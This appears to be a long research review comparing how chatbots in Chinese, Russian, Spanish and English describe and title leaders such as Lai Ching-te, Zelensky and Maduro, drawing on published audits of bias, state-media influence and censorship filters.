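### Western models that did worse in Chinese

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each passed two fewer questions in Chinese than in English. Ko suggests that text from mainland China, the source of much Chinese text online, contaminated the models' training data. However, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two more questions in Chinese, and a gap of two questions is not statistically significant (exact p = 0.5).

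The failed Chinese answers more often included phrases such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China", which attribute a view without endorsing it. Some of these answers may therefore have failed because they explained Beijing's position, which the English answers left out. Ko similarly suggests that large models may use phrases on the forbidden list when they try to present both sides.

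If that is right, the difference matters less than the word "fail" implies. For the president question, the model would have used a plain title in English and an attributed one in Chinese. Readers in the two languages would get different amounts of context but could still agree on who holds the office.

An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, helped design the study's questions, sent them to the models, analysed the results and drafted the paper. Ko acknowledges that this could favour Claude, though GPT-4o Mini did better than Claude in both versions.

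### What the totals say about the president question

The paper gives totals across all ten questions but no separate result for the president question. Ko says the individual answers are in a public repository. For a few models, the totals are still enough to work out the result for the president question.

GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages, so it must have passed "Who is the President of Taiwan?" in both. Claude Opus 4.5 must have passed it in English but may have failed it in Chinese, where the model failed two questions. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 must have failed it in both languages.

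A fail could mean several things. Some of Qwen3 Max's answers called Taiwan a province-level region of the People's Republic, and an answer like that would probably deny Lai's title. For other questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", the service returned an error, which suggests a filter. An error also counts as a fail, but it would not address his title.

A pass is also less informative than it looks, because the question already contains the word "president" and a model may simply repeat it.

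### Chinese chatbots give much the same answers in both languages

NewsGuard's July 2025 audit tested chatbots rather than bare models and is the better evidence on whether Chinese systems change with the language. Lin and Sadeghi tested Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Yuanbao on ten false claims from pro-Beijing sources, in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 40% of English answers and 42% of Mandarin ones, and corrected it in 40% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. These percentages are consistent with 150 answers in each language, which would make the difference in corrections about ten answers, and chance could easily produce that.

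The audit also counted answers framed from the Chinese government's perspective, whether or not they repeated a falsehood. These made up 51.33% of the English answers and 52.67% of the Mandarin ones, a difference of about two answers. This measure is more relevant to titles than the false-claim score, because an answer can deny that Taiwan has a president without saying anything false about Lai himself.

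When asked about Lai's identity card, four of the five chatbots responded that Taiwan is part of China, and the fifth returned an error. None of them said that Lai had the card. Lin and Sadeghi quote only Yuanbao as explicitly rejecting the title, so it is unclear whether the other three also denied that the office exists or just didn't mention it.

Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, announced similar findings on 16 November 2025 after inspecting the apps of DeepSeek, Yuanbao, Doubao, Yiyan (Ernie) and Tongyi (Qwen). According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025), the apps tended to produce statements such as "there is no so-called head of state in the Taiwan area".

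A Taipei Times report on the same inspection translates that statement as "there is no such thing as a national leader in Taiwan". Two differences between the translations matter to anyone counting titles. The earlier translation denies that there is a head of state, while this one denies that there is a national leader. Only the earlier one keeps the word "area", which marks Taiwan as less than a country.

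The bureau also quoted a claim that "Taiwan is currently governed by the Chinese central government". This implies that Lai holds neither the office of president nor any power. The second part is false, because Beijing does not collect Taiwan's taxes or command its army.

Inspectors scored the content against ten indicators from a Taiwanese evaluation centre, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but the published accounts do not include the questions, the query languages or the number of answers. The bureau was also warning citizens against the apps, so it had a reason to choose the worst examples. However, its quotations closely resemble the answer NewsGuard got from Yuanbao four months earlier, which makes them more believable.

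Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, compared more languages in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Its testers put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. Questions in English, French and Japanese got answers "almost identical" to those in Mandarin. The testers had set their accounts' location to New York, so the restrictions evidently applied to users outside China. The report mentions no question about Lai's title, but it supports NewsGuard's finding that changing the language has little effect on these chatbots' political answers.

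The tests also provide rare evidence of how much replies vary when a question is repeated. When the testers asked DeepSeek twice why the Chinese journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave two nearly identical replies. Scripted answers like these vary much less than ordinary ones. A single reply denying that Lai is president is therefore better evidence of such a chatbot's usual answer than a single "President Lai" is for a chatbot that composes each reply afresh.

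Some of the restrictions seem to act on text the model has already written. A DeepSeek answer comparing Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin as leaders appeared on screen and then vanished, which Reporters Without Borders attributed to the mention of Xi. Such a case is hard to classify in a study of titles, because the model produced a title and a reader might have glimpsed it. The sensible choice is to code it as a refusal and note that the text appeared first.

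### Refusals differ between Chinese companies

Chinese models fail in different ways. Tseng gave 200 Traditional Chinese prompts on sensitive Taiwanese topics to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi k2 and three American models, and labelled the answers by hand. DeepSeek directly answered only 10.3% of the sovereignty questions (confidence interval 2.6% to 23.3%). On other topics, it behaved much like the American models.

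Kimi's service blocked 7% of all prompts before the model could answer them, including 4 of the 50 neutral, factual questions about state institutions of the Republic of China. Tseng concludes that the filter reacts to signs that Taiwan is a state, even when the user expresses no opinion about sovereignty. The presidency is one of those institutions, so a neutral question about who holds it could trigger the filter. The audit had no English prompts, so it can't show whether an English speaker would see fewer blocks.

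In a study published in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers put more than 100 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. When asked about Taiwan's status, the Chinese models refused to answer, changed the subject or repeated government talking points, according to Euronews (2026). *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that removing a model's refusals still leaves a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script.

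One explanation for the refusals and talking points is that Chinese rules forbid AI services to produce content that promotes separatism. A company can comply by training the model to give an approved answer or by blocking the question. Users see talking points in the first case and a refusal in the second, and neither uses the title "President Lai".

### Western chatbots and Mandarin sources

NewsGuard's next audit tested ten Western chatbots and only one Chinese one, DeepSeek. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that the 11 chatbots repeated pro-Beijing falsehoods in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. Each rate is based on 220 answers to two kinds of prompt, a neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. Without DeepSeek, the rates come to roughly 23% and 31%.

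Half of the ten false claims were about Taiwan and half were about Western countries or international events. The error rate for the Taiwan claims was 33% in English and 38% in Mandarin. For the others, it was 15% in English and 25% in Mandarin. The chatbots made more mistakes about Taiwan in both languages, but the language made less difference there. The five-point gap on the Taiwan claims is about six answers out of 110, so users would have gained little by switching to English to ask about Taiwan.

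Lin and Blachez then searched the same answers for set phrases from Chinese officials and state media. One was "There is no such thing called Taiwanese president", and including it is the closest either NewsGuard audit comes to counting titles. Set phrases appeared in about 15 of the English answers (7%) and about 40 of the Mandarin ones (18%).

This is the clearest language effect in any of the tests on Taiwan, but it isn't a count of titles. The list also included "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" and phrases unrelated to Taiwan, such as "U.S. hegemony is over". The audit does not report how often each phrase appeared, so all 40 Mandarin answers could have contained other phrases instead of a title.

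The count does not separate DeepSeek from the Western chatbots either. DeepSeek gave 20 of the 220 Mandarin answers. If all 20 contained a set phrase, the rate for the Western chatbots would fall to about 10%, not much above the overall English figure. If none did, it would be about 20%. The conclusion that Western chatbots adopt Beijing's language in Mandarin therefore depends heavily on how many of DeepSeek's answers contained a set phrase.

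NewsGuard asked Pi, a chatbot made by the American company Inflection, to write a post spreading a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. Pi declined in English because the story was unverified, but in Mandarin it ignored the request and stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, much as DeepSeek had done in the 2025 audit.

A chatbot can repeat a pro-Beijing falsehood without using Beijing's title for Lai. NewsGuard asked Mistral's chatbot, Vibe, whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach him. The English answer said there was no credible evidence for this. The Mandarin answer said the petition was real and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, but in NewsGuard's translation it still called him "President Lai Ching-te". An audit of titles would therefore record no change between the two languages, even though the answers contradicted each other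 about the petition.

The English question called him "Taiwanese President Lai Ching-te". If the Mandarin version did the same, Vibe may have copied the title in its answer from the question. Google Translate, which produced the translation, may also have altered the title.

Titles can also enter an answer through the web pages a model retrieves. When asked about the same petition, Microsoft's Copilot cited an AmigoNews article headlined "Taiwan Region Leader Lai Faces Impeachment Push After 8M Sign Petition". AmigoNews is an English-language site in a network that, according to the French agency Viginum, is run by employees of Chinese state media. Lin and Blachez do not say whether Copilot used the headline's title for Lai, but the example shows that "leader of the Taiwan region" can reach a model through English pages as well as Chinese ones.

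### Why DeepSeek's results point in opposite directions

DeepSeek did worse in English in version A of Ko's benchmark but worse in Mandarin in the 2026 NewsGuard audit, where it repeated false claims in 30% of English answers and 50% of Mandarin answers. The simplest explanation is that both gaps are due to chance. NewsGuard's percentages come from 20 answers in each language, six of them false in English and ten in Mandarin. The difference is again four answers, so the exact p-value for the matched pairs of questions cannot be lower than 0.125.

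Both gaps could also be real, because the two tests penalise different behaviour. If DeepSeek answered an English question about the petition only with "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", it would fail Ko's rule without repeating the false story. If it answered in Mandarin that a third of the population had signed a petition against President Lai, NewsGuard would count a falsehood, but the answer might well pass Ko's rule because it mentions an elected president and uses none of the forbidden phrases.

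Ko sent questions to models through a programming interface, whereas NewsGuard tested public chatbots, which search the web. DeepSeek's Mandarin answer about the petition cited an article from the Chinese-language site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. None of the English answers in the audit cited Sputnik. A chatbot that relies on such pages when answering in Mandarin will make more mistakes in that language, even if the underlying model has the same political leaning in both.

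The dates also differ, and DeepSeek may have changed its model or filters between February and July 2026. Ko's Chinese questions used traditional characters, which could also have affected the answers if models associate that script with Taiwanese sources.

Tests with more answers or finer scales mostly suggest that Chinese models lean further towards Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models* (Lin and Fan, 2024) asked eight small models to agree or disagree with 20 statements about China and relations across the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese model GLM-4 sided with Beijing on 40% of the statements in Traditional Chinese and 15% in English. Qwen2 did so on 55% and 45%. Both models sided with Beijing even more often in Simplified Chinese.

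This contradicts the claim that Chinese models produce their strongest propaganda for English speakers, at least for the small models of 2024. The result does not concern titles. With 20 statements, the ten-point difference for Qwen2 amounts to two answers, while the 25-point difference for GLM-4 amounts to five and is stronger evidence.

A pass-or-fail score can also miss a language effect. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on Ko's questions in both languages, so the score could not show whether its answers were worse in one of them. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with an OpenAI model on 1,200 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. It rated the answers for propaganda and anti-American sentiment, and found that bias varied with both the language and the model.

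### A Taiwanese model that named Xi Jinping

A developer's country does not always predict whom its model will name as leader. In October 2023, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b. Users asked it in Chinese, "Who is our country's leader?" It answered "The country's president Xi Jinping", according to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024). Taiwan's president at the time was Tsai Ing-wen.

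The model had a Taiwanese developer and was based on Meta's Llama 2, an American model, but its answers came from mainland Chinese training material. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023), the researcher had converted this material from simplified to traditional characters without changing its content. The chatbot also gave 1 October as the National Day, named China's anthem and claimed that two institutions in Shanghai had created it.

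Academia Sinica withdrew the model on 9 October, within days of its release. Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, said the researcher had put out a program "that hadn't been fully tested" and invited the public to help test it.

The chatbot took "our country" to mean China, much as the models in Kim and Kim's study took "your country" to mean different places in different languages. Unlike Yuanbao, it did not deny that Taiwan has a president, and it might have given the right name if users had asked who the president of Taiwan was. But the people asking were in Taiwan, and to them, a chatbot from their own national academy had named Xi instead of Tsai.

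### Western and Chinese-developed models on this one title

The effect of a model's origin is larger and better supported than the effect of language. GPT-4o Mini passed ten more of Ko's questions than Qwen3 Max in each language, and the gap is the same in both versions of the scores. The largest gap between languages for any one model was four questions, for DeepSeek Chat, and it disappears in version B. The NewsGuard audits, which used a different measure, also found that DeepSeek made the most errors across the two languages combined, at 40%, though Mistral and You.com were close behind at 38%.

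A developer's nationality only roughly predicts a model's answers, because the two groups overlap. MiniMax M2 passed five of the ten questions in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed six. In Lin and Fan's test, the Chinese model Yi-1.5 agreed with Beijing on about a third of the statements in every language. TAIDE, a Taiwanese model, agreed on 40% in Traditional Chinese and 55% in English. A model's training data and its developer's later choices seem to matter more than where the company is based.

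The evidence on Lai's title is stronger for the Chinese chatbots than for the Western ones. NewsGuard's question about the identity card called him Taiwan's president, and Yuanbao rejected the title, a denial it cannot have taken from the question. A Western chatbot that calls him "President Lai" may only be repeating the user's wording, because both Ko's question and NewsGuard's contain the word "president".

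Chinese chatbots are therefore likely to give a denial or a refusal in either language when asked about Taiwan's president, so their answers will be fairly consistent. Western chatbots probably call Lai "president" in both languages most of the time, but mention Beijing's position more often in Chinese. None of these audits measured how often these chatbots use the title when the question gives only Lai's name.

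## Tests in Russian and Spanish

Researchers have tested chatbots in Russian on propaganda about the war in Ukraine, and in Spanish on election rules and political ideology. None of these tests recorded the titles chatbots gave Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, Nicolás Maduro, Delcy Rodríguez, Edmundo González or Juan Guaidó. The evidence on titles is therefore less direct than for Taiwan, where Ko asked who the president was. But a few published answers do contain titles, and the Russian tests found that language had large effects on answers to related questions.

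### Russian answers about the war

In January 2026, the research project Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, by the project's founder, Samokhodskyi (2026), reports results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, the assistant of the Russian search company Yandex. Two evaluators scored 126 answers, according to Res Publica's *Yandex*, an article republished by a Lithuanian civil-resistance group. That works out to one answer per question, chatbot and language.

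Alice's answers changed the most between languages. In Russian, it endorsed Kremlin narratives in six of seven answers and refused none of the questions. In English, it refused six of the seven. So at least five questions drew a refusal in English and an endorsement of Kremlin narratives in Russian. In Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report, *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

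Seven questions are very few, but chance would produce such a one-sided split in refusals only about 3% of the time.

A filter probably caused at least some of the English refusals. Samokhodskyi recorded the screen while Alice answered an English question about Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022. Alice first wrote that there was no convincing evidence that Ukraine had organised the killings, then replaced this with a stock refusal. In his op-ed *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi concludes that Yandex trained Alice to lie, but his methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says that the audit does not aim to prove intent or infer causes.

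DeepSeek changed less, adopting Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers by calling Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Nilsson-Julien adds that one of the seven (14%) contained misleading facts. Samokhodskyi describes DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, whereas Nilsson-Julien says they were mostly "fully or partially accurate". Even if Samokhodskyi is right, only three answers got worse in Russian, and three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

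The four Western chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. In 5–19% of cases, they presented what Samokhodskyi considers an established fact as a matter of perspective. These percentages combine the three languages, so they could miss a small difference between languages.

An auditor who shared his objection to "false balance" might mark an attributed title for Zelensky as a failure, while another might prefer it to a plain title. They would then disagree about which language had the better answers.

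One question did touch on the legitimacy of Ukraine's government. In Russian, Alice agreed that Nazis run the country, which is an attack on the government's character but doesn't imply that Zelensky's term has expired. DeepSeek's "coup" refers to a change of power five years before he won the presidency. The other questions Samokhodskyi describes are about who provoked the war, the Bucha killings, alleged bioweapons laboratories, the downing of flight MH17 and an alleged genocide in Donbas. Alice's answers make it plausible that it would call Zelensky "глава киевского режима" ("head of the Kyiv regime") in Russian, but they don't show that it does.

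Alice was more willing to answer in a later English test with different questions. In July 2026, Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US–Russian relations, asked five chatbots nine questions about the war. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) reports that Alice declined three. One of the refusals was in Russian, and when the testers asked Alice to respond in English, it named Russia as the country that had started the war.

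Some of these English answers include titles. Alice gave Putin and Zelensky the same lesser title, "the leaders of the conflicting states", when asked who could end the war. Claude and DeepSeek wrote "President" before Putin's name when asked who had started the war. Russia Matters did not compare languages, so we can't tell whether Alice would treat the two leaders equally in Russian.

### Earlier audits and refusals about Putin

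Western chatbots did much worse in Russian a few years ago. For *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots 28 questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian, first in October 2023 and again in May 2024. They compared the 504 answers with a baseline they drew up from expert and news sources. The table shows the percentage of answers that fully matched the baseline, with the 2023 figure first.

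| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, then Gemini | 64 → 75 | 96 → 61 | 56 → 25 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 46 → 64 | 64 → 54 | 46 → 57 |
| Perplexity | 61 → 96 | 64 → 89 | 4 → 82 |

The most striking gap was Gemini's in 2024, when it answered 21 of the 28 questions correctly in English but only seven in Russian. Even if the seven questions it got right in Russian were the seven it got wrong in English, the exact p-value would be about 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When Gemini mentioned the Kremlin's view, it rebutted that view every time in Ukrainian but only 44% of the time in Russian.

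Perplexity's 4% in 2023 was due less to politics than to its difficulty writing Russian at all. The chatbot gave no proper answer to 86% of the questions, which a tester who saw only the refusal rate might have mistaken for censorship.

The refusals about Putin look more deliberate. In 2023, Google's Bard answered every question in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it did not answer whether he was responsible for Russia's war crimes in Ukraine. By May 2024, its successor, Gemini, declined that question in all three languages. This made Google's chatbot more consistent but gave English and Ukrainian speakers less information than before.

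A second audit, Urman and Makhortykh's *The silence of the LLMs* (2025), found the same pattern across a wider range of questions about Putin. Bard consistently refused to answer them in Russian, even when Google Search could find the relevant information. Its behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, came from the Russian authorities. Google could have produced many of the same refusals by blocking sensitive political questions for its own reasons, so the match does not show that it was following Moscow's instructions.

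Urman and Makhortykh also found false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Bard was more prone than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, among whom the researchers count Zelensky. A chatbot can make a false claim about a leader without changing his title, as Mistral did in its Mandarin answer about "President Lai". It can also leave out a title without refusing to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals from answers that omit or play down key facts.

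The 504 answers that Makhortykh and colleagues collected could still be useful for a study of titles. Their question about war crimes refers to Putin only by his surname, so any title for him in the answers would come from the chatbot rather than the question. None of the 28 questions mentions Zelensky, but some answers may. Recoding the answers would take much less work than a new audit, though the results would describe chatbots that are now more than two years old.

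### Two transcripts that call Zelensky president

Titles appear in two full conversations with ChatGPT 5.2, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian, from *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026). In January 2026, Smirnov had the chatbot translate and analyse an English-language statement that Ukrainian civic groups published in May 2019, days after Zelensky took office. The statement listed "red lines" that he must not cross.

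In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while in Ukrainian it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" that restrained the government from below. Smirnov thinks the Russian analysis echoes Russian state media, which portray such groups as Western-funded and illegitimate.

Both transcripts call Zelensky "president", including in ChatGPT's own analysis. The Russian answer relied on his legitimacy by accusing the activists of trying to overrule a president who had just won 73% of the vote. An answer can resemble the Kremlin's account of Ukrainian politics and still call him "president" without qualification. The Russian translation also used "в Украине", the form of "in Ukraine" that the Ukrainian news site used in its report on martial law.

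This is weak evidence about how ChatGPT would title him today. The statement dates from 2019, when Moscow did not claim that his term had expired, and its heading already included the title "President of Ukraine". A better test would use an event after May 2024 and leave out his title.

Smirnov also held only one conversation per language. He treats the three prompts in each conversation as multiple observations, but each answer could influence the next. The Ukrainian analysis was also fairly critical. It pointed out that the signatories did not represent the whole people and compared their language to an ultimatum. Repeated conversations might show a smaller difference than these two suggest.

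### Spanish answers about elections and ideology

Early Spanish tests mostly measured accuracy. Before the 2024 US election, the nonprofit newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado asked five models questions about voting, in both English and Spanish. They found errors in about half of the Spanish answers and a somewhat smaller share of the English ones. Such errors are little evidence of whether a model would call Maduro "presidente" or "dictador".

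In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) measured the political leaning of five models. They gave each model the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. Each model rated its agreement with every statement four times per language, in a new conversation each time. The questionnaire gives two scores from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

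The models stayed on the economic left in all three languages, but their positions varied. To check whether the translation was responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with machine translations. They also reworded the questionnaire in every language by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far each model moved on the economic axis when the test language changed from English to Spanish. Positive numbers mean a move to the right.

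| Model | Official questionnaire | Machine-translated Spanish | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the official questionnaire, Spanish moved GPT-3.5 to the right, Mistral Large to the left and the other three models hardly at all. With reworded questions, Spanish no longer shifted GPT-3.5 but moved the other four models to the left. A tester who used only one version could have mistaken a result that depended partly on the wording for a stable property of the model, and the same could easily happen in tests of titles.

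Levy Yeyati and colleagues drew their main results from models without an assigned identity. In a side exercise, they told the models to answer as one of five Argentine political types: *peronista*, *kirchnerista*, *radical*, *macrista* or *libertario*. Qwen, which had shown no robust difference between Spanish and English without an identity, showed one under two of the five. Mistral Large had shown robust shifts without an identity, but no corresponding shifts appeared under any of the five. The effect of language on a title could therefore depend on what users reveal about their politics, which most audits leave out.

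The questionnaire includes no leaders or titles, and a model's position on the economic axis doesn't reliably predict which title it will give a leader. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's left-wing president, called Maduro's government a dictatorship in January 2025. A model whose answers on redistribution matched Boric's could also call the government a dictatorship, or it could defend Maduro.

Other researchers have found smaller language effects. Weeber and colleagues, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice tools in five Western European languages, including Spanish, and found negligible overall differences between the languages. It would be unwise to assume that Spanish changes a model's politics much, let alone in a particular direction.

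### Outdated and partisan titles for Maduro

On the morning of Maduro's capture, Wired got outdated answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity. The answers were in English, so they can't show whether language has an effect. They do show that outdated information, rather than bias, can lead a model to give Maduro a title that favours him.

The answers below are invented examples of what a chatbot might write in December 2026.

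| Answer about Maduro | Mentions the capture? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Maduro governs Venezuela as its president." | no | outdated information |
| "Maduro, the constitutional president, is a prisoner in New York." | yes | support for his legal claim |
| "The former president is on trial in New York." | yes | current information, with his claim treated as over |
| "The dictator Maduro rules Venezuela." | no | outdated information and a hostile title |

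Calling Maduro "president" after his capture is not necessarily an error, because he still claims the office and Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal has treated his absence as temporary, but saying that he governs is an error. A tester can check for that error with the follow-up question "Who runs the government in Caracas today?" If the model names Rodríguez but still calls Maduro "president" without qualification, outdated information is unlikely to explain the title.

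The tester should run this check in both languages, with web search on and off. If a chatbot writes "former president" in English and "presidente" in Spanish, but the difference disappears when both answers use current pages, the search probably caused it rather than a political leaning in Spanish.

### Languages that several governments share

Language effects may be smaller for Venezuelan leaders than for Lai or Zelensky, because no single government controls most of what people write about Venezuela in Spanish. About twenty countries use Spanish as an official language, and their governments disagree about Maduro. Cuba's president attended his inauguration in January 2025, while Argentina recognised González as the winner of the election.

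Chinese and Russian are also shared between countries, but less evenly. China has by far the most Chinese speakers, and its government controls the press there. The Russian government dominates the largest Russian-language news market. Smirnov suggests that Russian text about Ukrainian civic groups comes disproportionately from Russian state media and allied outlets, and that the model learned its Russian framing from them. He did not examine the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

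A simple calculation shows how much the mixture of sources could matter. Let *s* be the share of text about a leader that comes from one government's outlets. Those outlets use the leader's plain title at rate *a*, and everyone else uses it at rate *b*. A model that merely reproduced its pretraining text would use the title with probability

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If both groups have the same habits in each language, the difference between languages 1 and 2 is

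(*s*₁ − *s*₂)(*a* − *b*)

Language can have a large effect only if one government's outlets make up a much larger share of the text in one language than in the other, and those outlets title the leader differently from everyone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pro-Kremlin outlets write 75% of the Russian text about Zelensky and 5% of the English text, and that those outlets call him "president" 40% of the time while other outlets do so 90% of the time. The model would then use the plain title 35 percentage points less often in Russian than in English (0.70 × −0.50 = −0.35).

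Suppose that, before Maduro's capture, Venezuelan state outlets wrote 10% of the Spanish text about him and 2% of the English text, and that they always called him "presidente" while other outlets used the plain title 60% of the time. The plain title would then be about 3 percentage points more common in Spanish than in English (0.08 × 0.40). State outlets write a lot about their own leader, so their share may well be higher. If they wrote 40% of the Spanish text, the difference would rise to about 15 points, still less than half the Russian difference.

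If this argument is right, models should call Maduro "presidente" in Spanish only slightly more often than they call him "president" in English, and use "dictador" about as often as "dictator". Titles may vary more within Spanish, for example when a question contains Argentine or Cuban expressions. None of the Spanish tests above checked these predictions.

The tests could fail even if no government dominates Spanish text. The calculation assumes that other writers have the same habits in both languages, but the Spanish text about Venezuela might contain more opinion columns and the English text more news-agency reports. Columnists use "dictador" more freely than agencies do, so a model could prefer the hostile title in Spanish because it learned from more columns.

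Retrieval could also make chatbots' answers more alike across languages. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, including Spanish. Russian state-attributed content appeared in 18% of the answers, and the language of the question had little effect on how likely the chatbots were to cite it. If they also find similar sources on Venezuela in English and Spanish, the titles they give its leaders should differ less between the two languages than pretraining alone would suggest.

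Pretraining text can't fully explain the results in Russian either. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok endorsed no propaganda in Samokhodskyi's audit, although they presumably learned from much of the same Russian text as DeepSeek. Evidently, either post-training or a better search tool can counteract a one-sided mixture of sources.

Lukashenko would make a useful comparison with Zelensky. The European Union does not recognise him as the legitimate president of Belarus, but state media in both Minsk and Moscow call him "президент". If models absorb the usage of pro-Kremlin outlets, they should give Zelensky the plain title less often in Russian than in English, and Lukashenko more often. Weaker ability in Russian alone would not be expected to produce opposite changes for the two leaders.

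## Audits of how favourably models describe leaders

Researchers have run much larger tests of whether the query language changes how favourably a model portrays leaders and governments. One covers 3,991 political figures, enough to detect effects that seven questions about a war would miss. The researchers scored whole answers and did not count titles. Their results are most useful for estimating how much of a difference comes from the language and how much from the developer. Some have published the answers, so someone could still count the titles in them.

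### Chinese and English answers about China's leaders

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked commercial models in English and Chinese about political leaders, institutions and systems. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared the two answers to each question, unlabelled and translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese question in 75.3% of pairs. When the questions weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would have by guessing. This control matters because Chinese text might sound warmer in translation, whatever its subject.

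The human test used only 70 questions about China. For a larger set of 828 questions about six countries, Waight and colleagues replaced the human readers with a judge model. On China, the judge rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 68.8% of pairs from Claude Sonnet, 72.6% from GPT-3.5, 84.0% from GPT-4o and 88.2% from Claude Opus. The GPT-3.5 figure is close to the human one, which suggests that the judge's ratings are similar to people's. The larger model in each family showed the difference more often.

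These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was warmer, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always only slightly warmer would score 100%.

The difference extended to governments on good terms with Beijing. For Russia and North Korea, the judge chose the Chinese-language answer in 53.5% to 77.8% of pairs, depending on the model. For Britain and the United States, it did not clearly favour either language's answer. A Chinese speaker who asks about Vladimir Putin may therefore get a warmer answer than an English speaker does. An audit of Volodymyr Zelensky's title should include Chinese as well as Russian.

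Because test questions can be unlike those people really ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The four models in the original audit are now old. *Model Audit*, a rerun reported on the project's website, covers nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine portrayed Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, this time according to a panel of six judge models.

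DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China in only 59% of comparisons. Its English answers were also strongly favourable to China and described the country's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just", so the small gap did not indicate neutrality. In a separate comparison between models, it was the most pro-China in both languages. Comparing a model's answers only with each other can't detect a bias that is the same in both languages.

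Refusals were a bigger problem in the rerun. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, often citing a policy of non-interference when the question was about a leader outside China. Under the original rules, the judge compared a refusal with the answer in the other language, and the refusal usually lost. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions in Chinese only, and those refusals all lost while the other 80 pairs split evenly, the Chinese answers would win 40% of the time and the model would seem to favour China more in English. The rerun corrects this error by leaving out every question with a refusal, but this discards many questions about foreign leaders, which matter most for a title audit.

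### Some languages may be warmer towards everyone

A model that praises Xi more in Chinese than in English may be biased towards Beijing, or it may praise all leaders more in Chinese. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed to distinguish these explanations. They asked eight models 39 questions about each leader in English and Mandarin. They adapted the questions from opinion surveys, and one example is whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. The leaders were those of 197 states as of April 2025, a list that included Taiwan.

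Models had to choose one of four answers, from strongly disapprove (1) to strongly approve (4). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rescaled each answer *x* with the formula

*s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5

so that −1 is the least favourable score and +1 the most favourable. They averaged the 39 scores for each leader, then averaged the leaders in two groups, authoritarian and democratic. The table shows how much each group's average rose or fell when the language changed from English to Mandarin.

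| Model | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 |
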